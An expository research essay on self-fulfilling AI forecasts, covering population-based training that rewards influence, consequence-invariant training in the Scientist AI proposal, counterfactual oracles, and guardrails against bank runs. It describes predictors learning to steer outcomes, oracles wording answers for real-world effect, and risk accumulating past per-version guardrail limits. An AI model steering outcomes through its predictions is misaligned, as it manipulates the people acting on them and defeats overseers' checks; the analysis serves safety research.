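| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the learner's score by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. The researchers trained the learner to maximize only its score in the current round, so it should always defect. A learner that cooperates has learned to gain points by influencing later rounds.

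Learners given ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added population-based training, which regularly replaces the worst fifth of a group of learners with copies from the best fifth. Hubinger had already suggested that this method might reward influence over later questions. Learners in large populations often failed, even though the researchers had not changed how they measured performance. More frequent replacement also made failures more common.

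Looking further ahead was only part of the explanation, because learners failed even when the researchers compared them after every round. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it is already receiving the benefit when it is compared. The same correlation led Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, to keep cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, even without a population or outer loop.

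Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that a different learner benefits from each one's influence. This reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, although groups of ten learners compared after every round still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

It did not work well in the third experiment, which simulated a news service where showing people an article made them more interested in its topic, and people who disliked what they saw used the service less. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and drove some groups of users away faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, the population-based ones caused more change only when accuracy was above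 60%, which suggests that a system must be fairly accurate before it can exploit its influence.

The researchers built the influence into all three simulations, and the learners were tiny by today's standards. The experiments show that selection can reward influence when nobody intends it to, but they don't show how often this happens in deployed systems.

### What consequence-invariant training forbids

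Bengio and colleagues try to rule out such selection. In their design, the training objective, the updates to the model and the choice of checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) must not reward a Predictor for the real or predicted effects of publishing its answers. Training may still teach the Predictor to forecast these effects, as long as it doesn't favour a Predictor for having good ones.

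The rule about checkpoints matters because choosing the most accurate one can mean choosing the one that causes more bank runs, even though the choice seems harmless. Suppose developers try out two checkpoints at many banks like the one above, and one publishes 26% while the other publishes 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the average squared error is 0.19 for the first and 0.09 for the second, so the developers would keep the second, which causes more than three times as many runs. Bengio and colleagues explicitly forbid choosing checkpoints by their error after deployment. Developers may compare them only by measures calculated from the fixed dataset, whose outcomes neither checkpoint could have changed.

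The Scientist AI design also defines consequence-invariant training mathematically. If two possible futures share the same past and are equally likely before anyone deploys the Predictor, exchanging them should make no difference to training. For example, suppose a point moves one step left or right at a time, and the chance of a step to the right equals the probability the Predictor publishes for it, as long as that is between 25% and 75%. Any answer in this range is self-consistent, so a Predictor could steer the point to position 10 by publishing 75% when the point is to the left of 10 and 25% when it is to the right. A consequence-invariant Predictor cannot do this, because any pull towards 10 would have to come with an equal pull towards −10.

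The definition does not stop a Predictor from steering the point to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. It also gives less protection in the bank example, where a run and a quiet month are not equally likely and so cannot simply be swapped. Bengio and colleagues add that the property is hard to test from a system's behaviour, and that they have not fully worked out how it relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences.

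### Keeping the line of models that did well

The plain rule and the mathematical definition both describe a single training run. Bengio and colleagues say in their introduction that deployment outcomes should not shape the selection of future Predictors either, but a developer could follow the rules within every run and still use those outcomes to select the next Predictor.

Suppose a company develops eight lines of forecasters, each with its own data-labelling method, network design and Scaffold. Every year it trains a new version of each line on a fixed dataset, with no reward for consequences. It also closes the half of the lines whose versions from the previous year were less accurate in use. After three years, one line is left. If one of the eight tended to publish the higher of two self-consistent answers, its accuracy would have given it an advantage every year. The company has recreated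 population-based training, with a year between selections.

This selection is weaker than in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. Population-based training copies a successful learner's parameters, whereas each new Predictor is meant to start from random ones. Only the design passes from one version to the next, so selection can favour influence only if something in the design produces it. Selection between a few lines also carries little information, since choosing one of eight amounts to three yes-or-no choices. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a harmful Predictor acting as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to make 10,000 coordinated mistakes. If each mistake occurs independently in 1% of Predictors, finding one that makes them all would take about 66,000 yes-or-no choices.

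But a single preference for the higher self-consistent answer could affect thousands of banks at once. Bengio and colleagues note that the calculation with independent mistakes is only an illustration and that their theorem does not rely on it. Selection over a few years is unlikely to produce an elaborate plot, but it could easily favour a simple bias like this one.

The company could avoid rewarding influence by testing all eight lines on the same fixed records. If it tested each line only on records from its own customers, a line that had made its customers more predictable would get an easier test. Shared records work like context swapping, since every line benefits from whatever one of them did to the data. Earlier forecasts would still bias the records, but no line would be rewarded for causing that bias.

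If forecasts keep failing after deployment, however, developers need to find out why. They could use the failures to look for faults and then judge the repaired version on fixed records. Some selection would remain even then, because nobody has a reason to look for faults in a forecaster that causes its own successes. Customers also select forecasters by moving to the one with the best record. If its developer can then afford to train more successors, no rule about training can remove this reward for influence.

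### Limits the authors acknowledge

Bengio and colleagues specify what a contextualization program must achieve but not how to build it, and they accept that it would sometimes mislabel a record. They also assume that a Predictor trained mostly on reports of what people said will learn to answer questions about what is true. They give arguments for this assumption and suggest ways to test it.

Their main safety result is a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

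chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training error, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in 10,000. Neither number can be calculated directly in practice. Bengio and colleagues argue that both should be small for harms that require many coordinated mistakes, but they have not proved this for any specific harm.

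The result also measures danger by the Bayesian posterior probability, not the true probability. If the March panic leaves version 2 uncertain whether forecasts cause runs, the correct posterior probability of a run in April without a forecast is 35%, even if the bank is sound and the true probability is 10%. A Predictor that answers 35% has done exactly what it was trained to do. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems do not settle whether a finite dataset contains enough information to recognise a danger.

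Finally, the guarantee covers only a single Predictor, and the paper leaves the interaction of several to future work. This matters whenever an old version stays in use alongside its successor. Suppose versions 1 and 2 are both about to publish a 90% chance of a run, and each correctly predicts that the other will. As with the rival companies' oracles, withholding one forecast would leave the other in place, so each guardrail would calculate that its own answer adds no risk. Both would publish, although the chance of a run would be only 26% if neither did.

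## Can the whole history be left out, and would the answer be useful?

Two versions of a forecaster can start a bank run together even if each one leaves out its own answer. A designer might therefore want to leave out everything the system has published. Before anyone can estimate what would have happened if the system had published nothing, they have to decide what that question means.

"If the forecaster had never published anything, customers would have withdrawn 10%" is a counterfactual conditional, a statement about what would have happened if something false had been true. It doesn't specify when the imagined history departs from the real one or what replaces the forecaster.

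### When does the imagined history begin?

Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, starts from a puzzle. Suppose the laws of nature and the state of the world long ago together determine everything that happens. If you had blinked once more while reading the last sentence, either the distant past would have been different or something would have broken a law of nature. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, accepted that a law would have been broken. He thought history would have been exactly the same until shortly before the blink, when a "small miracle", probably inside your head, would have led to it. Dorr would rather keep the laws and let the past differ very slightly, all the way back. Small differences tend to grow quickly, so a past that differed by less than anybody could notice might still have led to an extra blink.

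For a bank, the two accounts are nearly equivalent. Both support what Dorr calls "Holding History Fixed", the ordinary habit of assuming that the facts we would normally mention about earlier times stay true until shortly before the change. If we exclude only October's forecast, the imagined history departs from the real one at the end of September. If we exclude every forecast, it departs just before the first one, ten years ago, and we can't take anything after that date for granted.

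Small differences can grow much more over ten years than over a month. A bank that went without one forecast still has the same managers and nearly the same customers. After ten years without forecasts, it might have merged with a rival or hired a reckless director, for reasons that have little to do with forecasting. The untouched outcome is therefore an average over many ways those years could have gone. The 10% figure in the bank examples doesn't show this variation, because it is based on the assumption that s would have been the same however those years had gone.

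Context also affects what a counterfactual means. Dorr borrows an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Someone looking out of a tenth-floor window might reasonably say, "If I had jumped, I would have been killed." In another conversation, the same person might say that they would have jumped only if someone had put up a safety net. In the second case, the speaker imagines a different past to explain the jump.

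The question about the forecaster has the same ambiguity. Perhaps it never published because its founders went into another business, or because nobody knew how to build such a system. In the second case, its rivals wouldn't exist either. A designer has to specify which case the predictor should assume.

### What would have taken the forecaster's place?

Even if the founders had chosen another business, people would still have wanted forecasts. Rubi and Johannes point out that removing an oracle leads its users to look for another system that can answer their questions.

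Suppose again that s is 10% and b is 0.5, that customers react only to the current forecast, and that every forecaster publishes self-consistent figures. With the real forecaster, customers withdraw 20%. The following table shows how much they would have withdrawn without it.

| What takes the forecaster's place | Withdrawals | Apparent effect of the real forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 10 points |
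| A rival with half as much influence | 13.3% | 6.7 points |
| An equally influential rival | 20% | 0 points |

In the last row, the forecaster seems to have had no effect, although forecasts have doubled withdrawals. All three rows are reasonable answers to "What if this forecaster had never published?", so the designer must choose one.

One way to avoid the choice is to imagine a world where nobody can build an oracle. Rubi and Johannes think this would make some answers less useful, because that world is so different from ours. They expect a world without AI might still produce useful research on AI safety, but not good policies for delaying the deployment of advanced AI. It's also unclear which systems to remove. Many existing machines make predictions, and people can create an asset bubble without any machine.

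Rubi and Johannes suggest filling the gap with a simpler oracle that always gives a fixed set of probabilities. For example, the designer might imagine a bank where this placeholder publishes 12% every month. Customers would then withdraw 10 + 0.5 × 12 = 16%. The placeholder's forecast still influences this outcome, but the designer knows exactly what that influence is. The real oracle must not be able to choose the placeholder, or it could choose one that suits it.

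### Training on text from before the first answer

The most direct way to keep the forecaster's influence out of the data is to use only data from before its first forecast. Some researchers already train language models only on text from before a fixed date, but for a different reason. If economists test whether a model could have predicted share prices in 2015, its training data must not include text from 2016 that reports those prices.

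In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on web pages in date order, saving a copy each time training reached the end of a year from 2013 to 2024. The largest model's 2024 copy scored an average of 58.1% on seven tests of reading, science and common sense. Gemma-3-4B, a Google model of similar size without yearly cut-offs, scored 69.2%. Kelly and colleagues attribute such gaps largely to differences in model size and amount of training.

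This is plausible for the 2024 copy, because a model trained on the web up to December 2024 has missed little that these tests cover. But the result is weaker evidence about early cut-offs, and the gap is still substantial. Gemma-3-1B, with a quarter as many parameters, scored 58.5%. A developer whose first system came out last year would lose only a year of text, but would still have to train a new model with a strict cut-off.

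Models with much earlier cut-offs show what happens when text is scarce. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from books in Harvard's library. They compared it with other models on easy science questions and on a test of choosing how a description of an everyday situation continues. Guessing would score about 25% on either.

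| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Easy science | Everyday situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 36.1% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 65.9% |

Part of the difference comes from the wording of the tests. When the researchers rewrote some of the everyday situations in pre-1800 style, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, which was still 14 points higher.

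The early models also do poorly on questions about events from before their cut-offs. Luo and colleagues tested them on such events and counted an answer as correct only if it gave the right year and some further information. The better of two TypewriterLM versions answered correctly for 6.2% of events, and Talkie for 34.5%. The amount of training doesn't explain all of this weakness. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, compared Talkie with a modern twin trained with the same amount of computation but on recent web pages, and the twin did better.

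Even a strict cut-off lets some later text through. TypewriterLM's training data included text about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both leaks to journals catalogued under the year the series began, which let volumes from decades later pass the filter. In their tests, such leaks affected less than 1% of later events. But they warn that later social values may also have leaked in, and these are much harder to detect than a date. Similarly, a web page dated by its first version could let in a forecaster's influence through later edits.

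For the bank, the main difficulty is that the old data describe an old bank. The developers could try to update them with recent facts that the forecaster didn't influence. Suppose that before the first forecast, withdrawals followed the rule

withdrawals = 6 + 2 × interest gap

where the interest gap is how many percentage points more its rivals pay on savings. If the gap is 2 today, the rule gives 10%. But if the managers raised their own rate by a point because of the forecasts, the gap would otherwise be 3, and the correct figure is 12%. The developers would have to know how every input had responded to ten years of forecasts, and the rule itself might have changed in that time.

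### Removing the system's text

The developers could instead keep recent data but remove whatever the system wrote. They might use a provenance record, a list of everything the system published and when, to find matching passages in the training data and delete them. They might also watermark the system's text with a faint statistical pattern that a detector can recognise in copies. Rewording can weaken the pattern, and mistakes in the records would let some text through, as mistaken journal dates did for TypewriterLM.

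Even a perfect record would not capture the forecaster's indirect effects, and neither would a perfect filter for generated text. If the bank's forecasts and withdrawals have both been 20% for years, deleting every forecast still leaves the monthly withdrawals of 20% in the data.

Deleting the forecasts also removes evidence that contextualization would keep. If customers withdrew 15% after a forecast of 10%, and 17.5% after a forecast of 15%, someone who has both the forecasts and the withdrawals can start to work out how strongly people react to a forecast.

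### Working backwards from successive forecasts

Hardt shows how to use both columns. His method needs only three successive forecasts from a model that the operators retrain after each one. In the simple bank, each forecast equals the previous month's withdrawals, so

second forecast = s + b × first forecast

third forecast = s + b × second forecast

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes s and leaves

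b = (third − second) / (second − first)

s = second − b × first

With forecasts of 10%, 15% and 17.5%, b is 2.5/5 = 0.5 and s is 15 − 0.5 × 10 = 10. The method recovers the untouched outcome even though customers had read a forecast in two of the three months that produced these figures.

The calculation would work even if the operators published a forecast every month. If they started by publishing 80%, the next two forecasts would be 50% and 35%, and the calculation would again give 0.5 and 10. It also works if the forecasts are growing without limit. If the operators use a penalty d on large forecasts, they only need to multiply both results by 1 + d. Hardt can even let b differ from bank to bank, because the calculation uses each bank's forecasts separately. This would solve the earlier problem of the famous bank and the obscure one, whose forecasts settled in the wrong order.

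The formula for b works only while the forecasts are changing. Once they settle at 20%, it becomes zero divided by zero. Just before that, the changes are so small that random variation hides them. For example, if the last three forecasts were 19.84%, 19.92% and 19.96%, an error of 0.1 points in one month's withdrawals would be larger than either change.

The operators could make the published figure vary again by publishing 15% for a month instead of 20%. Customers would withdraw 17.5%, which again gives a b of 0.5 and an s of 10. But the operators would have to publish a figure they knew to be wrong. A holdout set avoids this where a forecaster can use one.

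#### When depositors remember

The calculation fails if customers also react to last month's forecast. Suppose, as in the earlier example,

withdrawals = 10 + 0.3 × this month's forecast + 0.4 × last month's forecast

After a month without a forecast, the first three forecasts are 10%, 13% and 17.9%. Hardt's formula then gives a b of 4.9/3 = 1.63 and an s of 13 − 1.63 × 10 = −3.3. Customers can't withdraw a negative share of deposits, so the operators would notice that something was wrong, though they might not notice it later.

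| Three successive forecasts | Inferred b | Inferred s |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 13, 17.9 | 1.63 | −3.3 |
| 13, 17.9, 20.6 | 0.54 | 10.8 |
| 17.9, 20.6, 23.3 | 1.03 | 2.1 |
| 20.6, 23.3, 25.2 | 0.69 | 9.2 |
| After many more months | 0.80 | 6.7 |

The estimates settle at an untouched outcome of 6.7%, which looks plausible but is a third too low. Someone who checked only whether the estimates had stopped changing would accept this figure.

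If the operators know that customers remember exactly one month, they can add last month's forecast to the equation. The equation then has three unknown numbers, and the five forecasts from 10% to 23.3% are enough to recover them as 10, 0.3 and 0.4. Hardt describes a similar calculation for models with several parameters that influence one another. That calculation needs enough changes in different directions.

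But the longer customers remember forecasts, the more forecasts the operators need. If customers remember them for a year, the operators need 27 successive forecasts, and nothing else about the bank may change in the meantime. Hardt notes that his formula for b no longer works if the stable signal or people's reactions change. For instance, if s rises from 10 to 11 just before the third forecast in the simple bank, that forecast is 18.5% instead of 17.5%. The formula then gives a b of 0.7 and an s of 8, which makes the bank look stronger when it has become weaker.

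Lasting effects are even harder to detect. Suppose ten years of older forecasts have made customers permanently more nervous, which adds 3 points to withdrawals every month. A new model's forecasts would be 13%, 19.5% and 22.8%, and the formula would give a b of 0.5 and an s of 13. These figures look normal because the extra 3 points no longer vary with what the forecaster publishes, so the formula counts them as part of the stable signal. The formula can at best exclude the current model's answers. We could detect the 3 points only with data from before the older models, or from similar customers who never saw their forecasts.

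### Heitzig's alternative

None of these methods reliably recovers a world without the system, and Heitzig would not want an oracle to describe that world anyway. His objection that people do read the answer is even stronger against a world where the system never published anything, because that premise contradicts ten years of facts rather than a single fact.

A question with a false premise can still be meaningful. Doctors ask what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment, and Dorr's examples show how easily people reason about what would have happened if they had skipped a breakfast they ate. Heitzig's objection is really about whether the answer is useful to someone who is about to act on it.

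His example of the founder and her startup shows how he would answer instead. If the oracle announced a 10%, 80% or 90% chance of success, the announcement would make that figure correct, though 80% is unstable because announcing a slightly different figure would lead away from it. If the oracle gives no answer, the chance is 40%.

Heitzig wants the oracle to report a set of probabilities, and considers when such a set is self-consistent. It isn't enough for the chance of success to lie within the set once the founder has read it, because the set containing only 10% and the set containing only 90% can both meet this condition. These two sets don't overlap, so there is no single smallest set to report. The range from 0 to 100% always meets the condition, but it gives her no information.

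He therefore requires that

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}

where C is the reported set, C′ is any part of it that the founder might decide to believe, and f(C′) is the chance of success if she does. (C′ may also be empty, which stands for no answer.) Whatever part she believes, the result must lie in the set, and the set must contain nothing else.

The oracle can find the smallest such set by starting with no answer, which leads to 40%, so 40% goes in the set. Believing 40% discourages the founder and her investors enough to reduce the chance to 31%, so 31% goes in too. She might then believe 31%, or keep both figures in mind, and each possibility adds another result. A smallest set exists by a theorem of Knaster and Tarski, because adding values to a set can add results but never remove any.

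In the example, Heitzig assumes that a wide range unsettles the founder and pulls the outcome back towards 40%. The smallest set then runs from 10% to about 26%, with a few separate points between there and 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90%, because nobody who starts from 40% would reach them. Heitzig also describes a more even-handed set that must include every self-consistent figure. Here it runs from 10% to 90%. Somebody still has to choose between the two sets, but they can do so openly and in advance, so the choice isn't left to the oracle.

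The oracle also has to know how people would react to every set it might report. Heitzig leaves open how it could learn this when only the answer it actually gives produces an outcome.

#### The baseline has a past

Heitzig's 40% is the chance of success if the oracle gives no answer today, but the oracle's earlier answers may have affected that chance. Suppose it has spent years praising startups like this one, so that investors are already eager and the chance without an answer is 85%. In the simple cases where Heitzig's range runs from the chance without an answer to a self-consistent figure, the range would then be 85% to 90% instead of 10% to 40%.

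Heitzig's rule prevents the oracle from choosing between these answers today. But if earlier answers moved the baseline past 80%, they have in effect already determined the choice. To prevent this, a designer would need a baseline without the earlier answers, and would again have to estimate the untouched outcome.

### The case for imagining an unread answer

Rubi and Johannes observe that if an oracle ignores the consequences of its own prediction, as it does with a counterfactual question, the rest of the world stays the same whatever it predicts, so only one prediction is valid. Heitzig's sets are meant to provide the same advantage. For the startup, the valid prediction is 40%. The bank whose curve crossed the diagonal at 10%, 40% and 95% would also have a single answer, so the oracle could not favor a run.

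This defence works best when only the present answer is left out. If the whole history is left out, the answer depends on whether a rival would have taken the predictor's place, so there is no single answer until the designer specifies whether one would. Leaving that choice to the designer still seems safer than leaving it to the predictor, because other people can read and criticise what the designer chose.

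An oracle can be harmful even when its question is clear. Rubi and Johannes compare a counterfactual oracle to a person who is asked whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight. The person knows the fight is fictional but may still choose an answer that will impress friends. An oracle could likewise describe an imagined bank while choosing its words for their effect on the real one. Nobody can check most imagined outcomes, so training might also favour imagined worlds that are easy to predict over accurate ones.

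Rubi and Johannes want an oracle that ignores every connection between its answer and the world, including connections that aren't causal. For example, if a rival uses an identical oracle, the first oracle's answer is evidence about what the rival will publish, even if neither affects the other. An oracle that took this into account might choose its answer based on what that answer implied about the rival's.

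They consider two ways to build an oracle that describes a world without itself:

- It could know that it exists and that people read its answers, but have the aim of describing a world in which they don't. Training on erased answers might produce this, but the oracle would still know about its influence on the real world.
- It could be unaware that it exists. Rubi and Johannes think this would be safer, but developers would have to find and remove the relevant knowledge from the model, or censor its training data. The oracle might still work out the truth from something as simple as the fact that machines can make predictions.

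Rubi and Johannes conclude that an oracle blind to all its effects would be ideal for safety, but is unlikely to arise by default, and that nobody knows how to train for it. The Scientist AI proposal later attempted part of this with a rule against rewarding a predictor for the consequences of its predictions, though that predictor still has information about its influence.

### Three uses for a forecast

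The best exclusion also depends on what people want to do with the answer. In the example of the bank whose customers remember last month's forecast, suppose the forecaster has published the self-consistent figure of 33.3% for years and no rival would have taken the forecaster's place. As before, customers would withdraw 23.3% if nobody read the present answer, and 10% if there had never been any forecasts.

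#### Forecasting next month

Heitzig is right that the imagined worlds are the wrong ones for a manager deciding how much cash to hold. If the forecaster is going to publish 33.3% again, the manager should prepare for withdrawals of 33.3%. With $1 billion in deposits, preparing for 23.3% would leave the bank $100 million short, and preparing for 10% would leave it $233 million short.

If only the manager will see the forecast and nobody else will notice that it's missing, 23.3% is correct. Customers still remember last month's forecast, so 10% remains far too low. Excluding the whole history helps forecast next month only if the earlier answers have stopped mattering, and then excluding only the present answer gives the same figure.

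#### Measuring the system's own effect

To measure an effect, we subtract what would have happened without its cause from what did happen. An operator deciding whether to publish this month should subtract the 23.3% that customers would withdraw without this month's forecast, which leaves 10 points. Someone asking how much harm the service has done should subtract the 10% that customers would withdraw if it had never published anything, which leaves 23.3 points.

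A regulator deciding whether to close the service needs to know instead what would happen if the service stopped now. At this bank, withdrawals would be 23.3% in the first month and 10% after that, because customers remember only one month. If customers had longer memories, or had permanently moved their money elsewhere, withdrawals might take years to reach the untouched outcome, or never reach it.

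The figure for total harm also depends on what would have replaced the forecaster. If an equally influential rival would have published the same forecasts, the forecaster could truthfully say that customers would have withdrawn just as much without it. An honest report of its effect should therefore give the figure both with and without a replacement.

#### Judging a harmful plan

Now suppose the bank's managers ask the predictor whether to send customers a letter about the bank's losses. They will cancel the letter if the predicted chance of a run is 50% or more. The chance is 10% without the letter but 90% with it, because earlier forecasts have made depositors nervous. If nobody had ever published a forecast, depositors would have taken the letter calmly and the chance would have stayed at 10%.

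If the managers ask whether there will be a run, no answer is self-consistent. A prediction of 90% leads them to cancel the letter, so the chance falls to 10%, and a prediction of 10% leads them to send it, so the chance rises to 90%. They need to know what would happen if they sent the letter regardless of the prediction. That question excludes the effect of the present answer on their decision, and its answer is 90%.

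If the predictor left out the whole history, it would give 10%, and the managers would send the letter. To judge whether a plan is dangerous, the predictor has to describe the depositors who will actually read the letter, including all the ways earlier forecasts have affected them.

The untouched outcome is useful when harm builds up gradually. Suppose the chance of a run starts at 10%, the managers propose a new plan every month, and each plan permanently raises the chance by 4 percentage points. A guardrail blocks any plan that would raise it by more than 5 points. If the guardrail compares each plan with the situation just before it, every plan passes, and after ten months the chance is 50%. If it compares the result with what the chance would be if the system had approved nothing, it blocks the second plan, which would bring the total increase to 8 points. The Scientist AI proposal's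 baseline for overall safety leaves earlier versions' answers in place, so risk could build up from one version to the next without exceeding the limit for any of them.

The operators may not need to reconstruct a whole untouched history to prevent this. They could record the predicted increase each time they approve a plan and carry the total over to each new version. After the first approval, the total would be 4 points, so the next plan would push it over the limit. The total would be wrong if some effects faded or if two plans were more dangerous together than separately, but each entry would require the predictor to imagine only one decision going differently.
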